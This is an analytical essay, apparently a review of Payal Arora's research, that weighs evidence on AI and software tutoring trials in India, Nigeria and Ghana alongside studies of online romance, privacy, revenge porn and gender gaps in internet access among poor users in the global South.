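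The results in Peru and Delhi probably differed mostly because Peru bought hardware while the Delhi program provided teaching. But the Delhi pupils were also volunteers who got many hours of extra study in centres run by dedicated staff. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) caution that programs like Mindspark combine several components, so it is hard to say how much individual tailoring contributes.

A later trial removed some of these advantages. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) compared 40 public schools in Rajasthan that were given Mindspark with 40 that weren't. Whole classes took part, and the software replaced a quarter to a half of their maths and Hindi lessons, so pupils got no extra lesson time. After 18 months, pupils using Mindspark were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in maths and 0.20 in Hindi. Pupils in the other schools had learned so little that this lead meant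 at least 50% more progress. Scores on ordinary school exams didn't improve, perhaps because those exams test grade-level material that many pupils were still far from reaching.

In one respect, the Rajasthan trial supports Arora's view that technology should assist people instead of replacing them. Each school had a locally hired assistant who kept the computer lab running, and the regular teacher was expected to attend, keep order and answer questions. In the third year, groups of three or four schools shared an assistant to save money. Pupils then spent less time on the software and learned less in total, though as much per hour as before. This comparison was not randomised, but Muralidharan and Singh cite a similar finding from Pakistan, where video lessons helped when the programme trained and involved teachers and did harm when it didn't.

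In another respect, the Rajasthan trial fits Arora's argument less well. Software taught the pupils during what had been the teacher's lesson time, and they learned more as a result. The adults mattered mainly because they kept the machines working and the children at their desks. Mitra's mediator, who knew no biology, had a similar job. The evidence therefore supports keeping adults in the room, but it doesn't show that they have to do the teaching, which is a weaker claim than Arora's.

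### Arora on AI tutors

Arora writes in the book that the wealthy can treat self-directed learning as a kind of sabbatical, but "for the poor, it is Russian roulette with their future". In the BREAKER interview, her example of such an experiment among the rich was AltSchool, a Californian venture that left children with devices and playlists of lessons until their parents grew angry. Those families could presumably afford another school. She thinks such experiments are rare among rich children and routine among poor ones, and she complains more broadly that the poor serve as a testing ground.

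Arora sounds much more hopeful in *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, a 2026 interview with D+C. She says many children are the first in their family to go to school, and their parents can't help with homework or pay for tutoring. AI can tutor these children, she argues, and although it makes things up at times, "it is better than having no support at all". She insists that AI isn't replacing teachers, only being used where schooling is unavailable or poor, and that its popularity should push governments to reform their institutions. Her 2024 book *From Pessimism to Promise* makes the wider case for optimism.

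These positions are compatible because the risk depends on what the child would otherwise have. A government that buys devices instead of improving its schools risks children's education much more than a girl who goes to school and asks a chatbot about her homework in the evening risks her own. Arora has also long said that alternatives to school can shame schools into improving.

But Arora's standard of proof has changed. In 2010 she complained that nearly all the research on Hole-in-the-Wall came from the project's own team, and warned that children learning alone might absorb inaccurate material uncritically. In 2026 she accepts that AI tutors make mistakes, but cites no trial showing that they help anyway. She also says that AI is in many cases "providing better services than our institutions", which is close to Mitra's old defence of the kiosks.

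Trials of AI tutoring have been encouraging up to a point. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested it in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in the summer of 2024, pupils of about 15 could attend two 90-minute sessions a week after school, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers had three days of training. They opened each session with a prompt designed to make the chatbot tutor the pupils instead of giving them answers, then walked around keeping the pupils on task, but gave no lessons themselves.

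The researchers chose participants by lottery from the 52% of eligible pupils who were interested. Those who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. Unlike at the kiosks, girls gained more than boys, possibly because nobody had to compete for a seat.

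De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The whole programme lasted 18 hours, which suggests that pupils normally learn very little in a year. The lottery compared the programme with no programme, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of 18 extra hours of supervised English. All groups benefited, but better-off pupils and those with higher marks gained more, so AI tutoring could widen the gaps that Arora worries about. In Rajasthan, by contrast, Mindspark had helped weak and strong pupils about equally.

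The Nigerian programme fits Arora's older advice to use technology as an aid, but it doesn't test her newer claim about a child alone with a chatbot. A trial in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Pupils there got a phone for one hour a week to study maths independently with an AI tutor, and ended up 0.36 standard deviations ahead of pupils without one. In a trial in Türkiye, chatbots could improve pupils' maths but could also harm their learning if pupils used them as a crutch, and a version with prompts to prevent this did better. So a chatbot is probably "better than no support" if it makes the child do the work, but may not be if it does the homework for them. A child whose parents can't check the homework would also find it hard to tell which of these is happening.

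The 2026 interview also fits awkwardly with Arora's leisure thesis. Her examples of AI use include homework, health advice and Indian women planning a dinner that suits both elderly in-laws and children. She also mentions Afghan women who turn to chatbots to learn and to feel heard, and gay people in hostile countries who ask whether their feelings are normal. These last cases involve companionship and intimacy, which her thesis always covered, but none of the examples is about fun. Several match the virtuous, utilitarian user that planners imagined.

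She may have picked these examples because she was defending AI against its critics, much as Facebook picked the farmer who needed a weather report. Only records of what people ask chatbots could show how typical the examples are. Even if coursework and practical questions dominated chatbot use in poorer countries, that would not refute a thesis about online life as a whole. ASER's 2024 survey had already found that both study and social media use were common among rural Indian teenagers with smartphones, and a pupil who spends ten minutes asking a chatbot about an essay may spend the rest of the evening watching videos.

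## Romance, privacy and safety online

Surveys of internet use rarely cover flirting, so Arora's evidence on online romance comes mostly from fieldwork. One of her best examples is a cybercafé in the Himalayan town of Almora, where she volunteered and expected to find teenagers browsing the web. In a passage quoted by strategy+business, she describes instead how boys and girls sat behind computers and chatted with each other online, "occasionally stealing glances at one another". Their friends stayed just outside as escorts, in case anyone behaved badly.

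These teenagers were in the same room and could have talked, but typing was presumably safer because an adult looking in would see only young people using computers. Arora and Scheiber note that home telephones similarly gave women in the 19th and 20th centuries a private way to talk to suitors, when they had chaperones in public.

The café also suggests that friends can give each other privacy, as do the passwords that Arora's Himalayan teenagers shared. Among friends who also stand guard for each other, sharing a password is a sign of trust for as long as they stay friends, though a security specialist would call it a mistake.

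### Strangers on Facebook

Arora and Scheiber's study of Facebook romance covers 22 young people in Brazil and 22 in India, aged 14 to 27. The Brazilians lived in poor areas of Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte, and the Indians in Ludhiana, a northern city, and Isnapur, a small town near Hyderabad. The researchers interviewed the participants, ran focus groups, watched what they did on Facebook and photographed their phones, partly to check the security settings. They recruited them through a night school, community leaders and public squares, so differences between the groups may not hold for Brazil and India as a whole.

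About a quarter of the Indians' Facebook friends were strangers they never expected to meet. They chose these friends by their profile photos and posts, and liked jokes, spiritual sayings and anything romantic. In an earlier study of slums in Hyderabad and Chennai, a teenage boy said he searched for people with names like Jack or John. Arora and Rangaswamy (2015), in *Digital Romance in the Indian city*, explain that strangers might appeal because caste, class and gender keep people in slums apart, even though they live very close together. Facebook chat was also practical because it had no message limit, while India limited mobile users to 200 text messages a day in 2012.

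In the book, young Indian men befriend Brazilian women in particular. According to D+C's review, they do so because Indian women are unlikely to answer them and because having friends abroad raises a man's standing. The men daydream about meeting these women one day. But most of the Brazilians in Arora and Scheiber's study turned down friend requests from strangers. Other Brazilians may well be more welcoming, and a man who sends hundreds of requests needs only a few replies. Still, the interviews reveal more about the Indian men's hopes than about the Brazilian women's views of them.

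Some of the women who did reply were fake. A "fake girl" would befriend a young man, chat with him, perhaps send photos, and then ask him to top up her phone credit. According to D+C's review, she would go silent once he had paid. One man told the researchers he could spot such accounts by asking "how are you", because they nearly always answered "hot". Arora and Scheiber take this as evidence that privacy is partly a skill, which people learn as new dangers appear. That seems right, though this test would catch only fraudsters who put little effort into their replies.

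The Indian victims mostly lost small sums, but professional romance fraud costs victims far more. Malaysian police recorded 846 cases in 2012, with losses of 32 million ringgit, or about 38,000 ringgit per case. Those figures are old, come from a country outside Arora's research, and leave out victims who never went to the police. A young man whose family forbids him to date, for example, has an obvious reason not to report the fraud.

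### Hiding from the family

Arora's fieldwork suggests that people who value privacy confide in a platform that collects their data because they worry more about being watched by their families. In the slums of large Indian and Brazilian cities, an extended family often lives in one room, so a girl shares it with the people most likely to punish her for talking to a boy. Facebook may have more information about her than her father does, but he can take away her phone. One young Indian man asked the researchers why couples who want to kiss don't do it at home, but Arora and Scheiber point out that home was often as public as the street.

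In the interviews, though, participants in both countries struggled to define privacy, and many at first had "no idea" what they considered private. When they did make a distinction, they considered messaging apps private and Facebook public, and they knew that people were watching their Facebook pages. In *Fifty Shades of Privacy*, Arora adds that participants often erased their histories on WhatsApp but rarely on Facebook.

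The favela residents had other reasons for caution. Rodrigues, from Rio, kept his page to "happy things" because there was so much violence around him. Bruno wanted to use social media to talk about discrimination because people refused to listen when he tried to raise it elsewhere. Carlos let nobody else handle his phone. Yet many of the Brazilians in relationships gave their partners their passwords. According to the publisher's description, Brazilians also avoid geo-tagging, which means attaching a location to a post. This is presumably another safety measure in a neighbourhood with rival drug gangs.

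Poor people also care what companies and governments know about them. According to D+C's review, many young slum dwellers like shopping online but find it creepy when businesses target them personally. Data that a company holds can also reach people in their social lives. In the book excerpt in Engadget, Arora describes a partnership between Sesame Credit, the scoring system of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Baihe, a large matchmaking service. It let people look up the credit scores of possible spouses, and video gamers scored lower because the system treated gaming as a waste of time.

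Some people also have good historical reasons to fear the state. *Decolonizing Privacy Studies* (Arora, 2018) describes Samira, who lives in a slum in Gujarat and hesitates to declare that she is Muslim for India's biometric identity scheme. Hindu extremists have used state databases to find Muslims in the past. Johan, in a Cape Town township, is nervous about South Africa's Smart ID because the apartheid government used a population register to sort people by race. Arora writes in the excerpt that the poor have come to expect surveillance and even live with it, but these two cases show that people who expect it can still be afraid of it.

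### Does privacy matter to the next billion?

The publisher's description says that pundits obsess over privacy, cyberbullying and revenge porn (sharing someone's sexual images without consent in order to shame them), and asks, "do these things really matter in most of the world?" The question implies that they don't, but Arora's own research strongly suggests that they do. Her 2016 paper calls privacy a universal human need and reports that participants in both countries, primarily women, were "deeply concerned" about their reputations as stories of revenge porn spread.

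Arora made much the same point to BREAKER, saying that everyone cherishes privacy but people in developing countries care most about being safe in public spaces, including digital ones. Her example was a teenage girl in Saudi Arabia who is interested in a man on Twitter and fears that showing her face could get her tracked, jailed or killed. Arora gave no name or details, so the example isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it does explain why the usual Western remedy, more control over one's data, might seem irrelevant, since a consent form wouldn't stop a brother from recognising a photo.

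Arora objects to the popular conclusion that Saudis care less about privacy because they share more online. In one report on internet trends, 60% of Saudis said they shared "everything" or "most things" online, against 15% of Americans and 10% of the French. But the figures don't show whom people share with or whether they use their own names, and a woman who posts constantly could be using a false name to protect her privacy. The young women in Riyadh who organised a fashion show on YouTube, another of the book's cases, did want an audience. Arora argues that people like them want "selective visibility", which means choosing who sees them and how.

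This is why she distrusts privacy rules built around individual consent, such as the European Union's data protection regulation. They assume people can read and understand what they agree to, and she thinks they could burden young technology industries in poorer countries. But in the same article she criticises companies like Facebook and Google for collecting data where privacy laws are weak or absent. Her argument therefore supports different rules rather than none, perhaps ones that limit what companies may do whether or not a user has clicked "agree".

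Research by others mostly supports Arora against her publisher. In *Privacy Is Not for Me, It's for Those Rich Women* (2018), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues studied women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh whose relatives expected to borrow and inspect their phones. The women accepted sharing as normal but still kept some things private by locking their phones or particular apps, deleting messages, using private modes and avoiding some activities altogether. Their behaviour contradicts the view that privacy is a Western luxury, although the paper's title, a quotation from a participant, could serve as a slogan for that view.

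A second paper from the project, *They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go* (Sambasivan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019), examined online abuse, drawing on the experiences of 199 women in the same three countries and six staff of non-governmental organisations. Most participants regularly faced abuse, including stalking, impersonation and leaks of personal content. Bursztein, Sambasivan and colleagues (2019), summarising the work, attribute the particular risks in the region to patriarchal norms and the small number of women online. The study was qualitative, so the proportion who faced abuse can't be generalised to all South Asian women. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that cyberbullying matters there.

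A survey in 18 countries seems to contradict this. A paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, reports that women in India were not significantly more likely than men to say they had experienced online violence. The paper warns against taking this as good news and links it to strong patriarchal control in India. One possible explanation is that women who know the risks post less and avoid strangers, which would reduce abuse but also restrict their freedom. The consequences of abuse can also be worse for women even where the rates are similar. A vulgar message on a young man's page is a nuisance, but one woman in Arora's study worried that such a message on hers would damage her social status.

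### Shame, blame and the law

Arora and Scheiber found that the Indian women in their study were much more sympathetic to victims of revenge porn than the Brazilian women were, even though Brazil is more relaxed about sex and dating. Many of the Brazilian women at least partly blamed the woman in a leaked video. "Guilty is the person who let the other person take his or her picture," said Sandra, from Belo Horizonte. Aysha, from Isnapur in India, said that nobody had a right to judge.

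The researchers wonder whether shared restrictions create solidarity among Indian women. Alternatively, Brazilian women may hold each other more responsible for what they do with a camera because they have more freedom to decide. Both explanations are guesses, since the study had 44 participants, including both men and women.

In her post for LSE, Arora writes that revenge porn has deadly consequences far more often in patriarchal societies in the global South. This is plausible, but she gives no figures, and the death she describes was in Brazil, the more permissive of the two countries she discusses. A 17-year-old girl there killed herself after a sex video of her appeared online, and the case helped advance a bill against revenge porn.

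Arora and Scheiber also consider a proposal to let victims use copyright law to have images removed. In a survey of 864 victims, more than 80% of the images were selfies, so the victim would own the copyright. They are uneasy about treating a woman's image as property in societies that have long treated women as property. They also warn that laws meant to protect girls' "virtue" can enforce traditional morality, and they prefer laws based on equal rights. This danger is real, although a victim who wants the pictures removed quickly may not care much which principle the law rests on.

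### Girls without phones

Gender affects who gets online. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimated in its 2025 report on the mobile gender gap that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14% less likely than men to use mobile internet. About 885 million women were not using it, and in South Asia the gap was close to a third. People not yet online are therefore disproportionately women, and young men's internet use is an uncertain guide to what these women will want.

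The 2024 ASER survey of rural India found a similar gap among teenagers. Of the 14- to 16-year-olds who could use a smartphone, 36.2% of boys and 26.9% of girls had their own. Most of both groups therefore used someone else's, probably a parent's. Sharing a phone matters more for a girl than for her brother, because she may be in more trouble if a relative finds messages from a boy. Over half of the teenagers who used social media knew how to make a profile private, which again suggests that privacy isn't a foreign concern.

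Narayanamoorthy found the book's treatment of gender fascinating but brief, though the table of contents lists a chapter of about 19 pages called "Forbidden Love", after one on privacy. Arora discussed gender further in articles from the same years. In 2018 she pointed out that feminists have long distrusted privacy as an ideal because societies have used it to confine women to the home. She added that a woman can lose her right to privacy once religious leaders or other guardians of morality decide she has broken the rules.

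Arora later took up the subject that Narayanamoorthy had left to future scholars. *Good Girls Don't Go Online* (Bhatia, Arora and Pathak-Shelat, 2021) examines how girls from low-income communities assert their independence in using technology and at times comply with social norms. The book's claim that poor people are typical internet users would still be more convincing if it dealt at length with those whose families restrict their use. A girl who borrows her brother's phone for twenty minutes may want the same things as a teenager in Rotterdam, but she won't use the internet in the same way.

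### Pornography as sex education

Arora told BREAKER that Indians are among the world's biggest consumers of pornography, though India has over a billion people, so this doesn't show how much the average person watches. In the book, she uses pornography's popularity mainly to show that poor people are not the "asexual beings" that planners imagine. Dembowski, reviewing the book for D+C, thought she should have gone deeper. He wrote that pornography is often the only sex education teenagers get, and that nobody tells them it shows fantasies. He also thought that girls need reliable information on reproductive health and shouldn't have to find it through Google.

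*Is Porn the New Sex Education?* (2016), a brief from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, states that online pornography has become the main way young people learn about sex, increasingly in developing countries too. Governments, parents and religious leaders try to keep the subject out of public life, but mostly they only keep it out of the classroom. Sex educators then have to compete with pornography for an audience online.

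Arora evidently agrees. In a later D+C interview titled *The vast majority does not get any kind of sex education*, she discusses how adolescents with few options use the internet to explore who they are, and how girls face particular restrictions. But the criticism weakens the book's argument more than Dembowski suggested. If a teenager watches pornography partly to find out how sex works, he is looking for health information, just as the virtuous utilitarian does. Arora counts his viewing as leisure and an aid agency would count it as a waste of bandwidth, but neither label would prompt anyone to offer him more accurate information.
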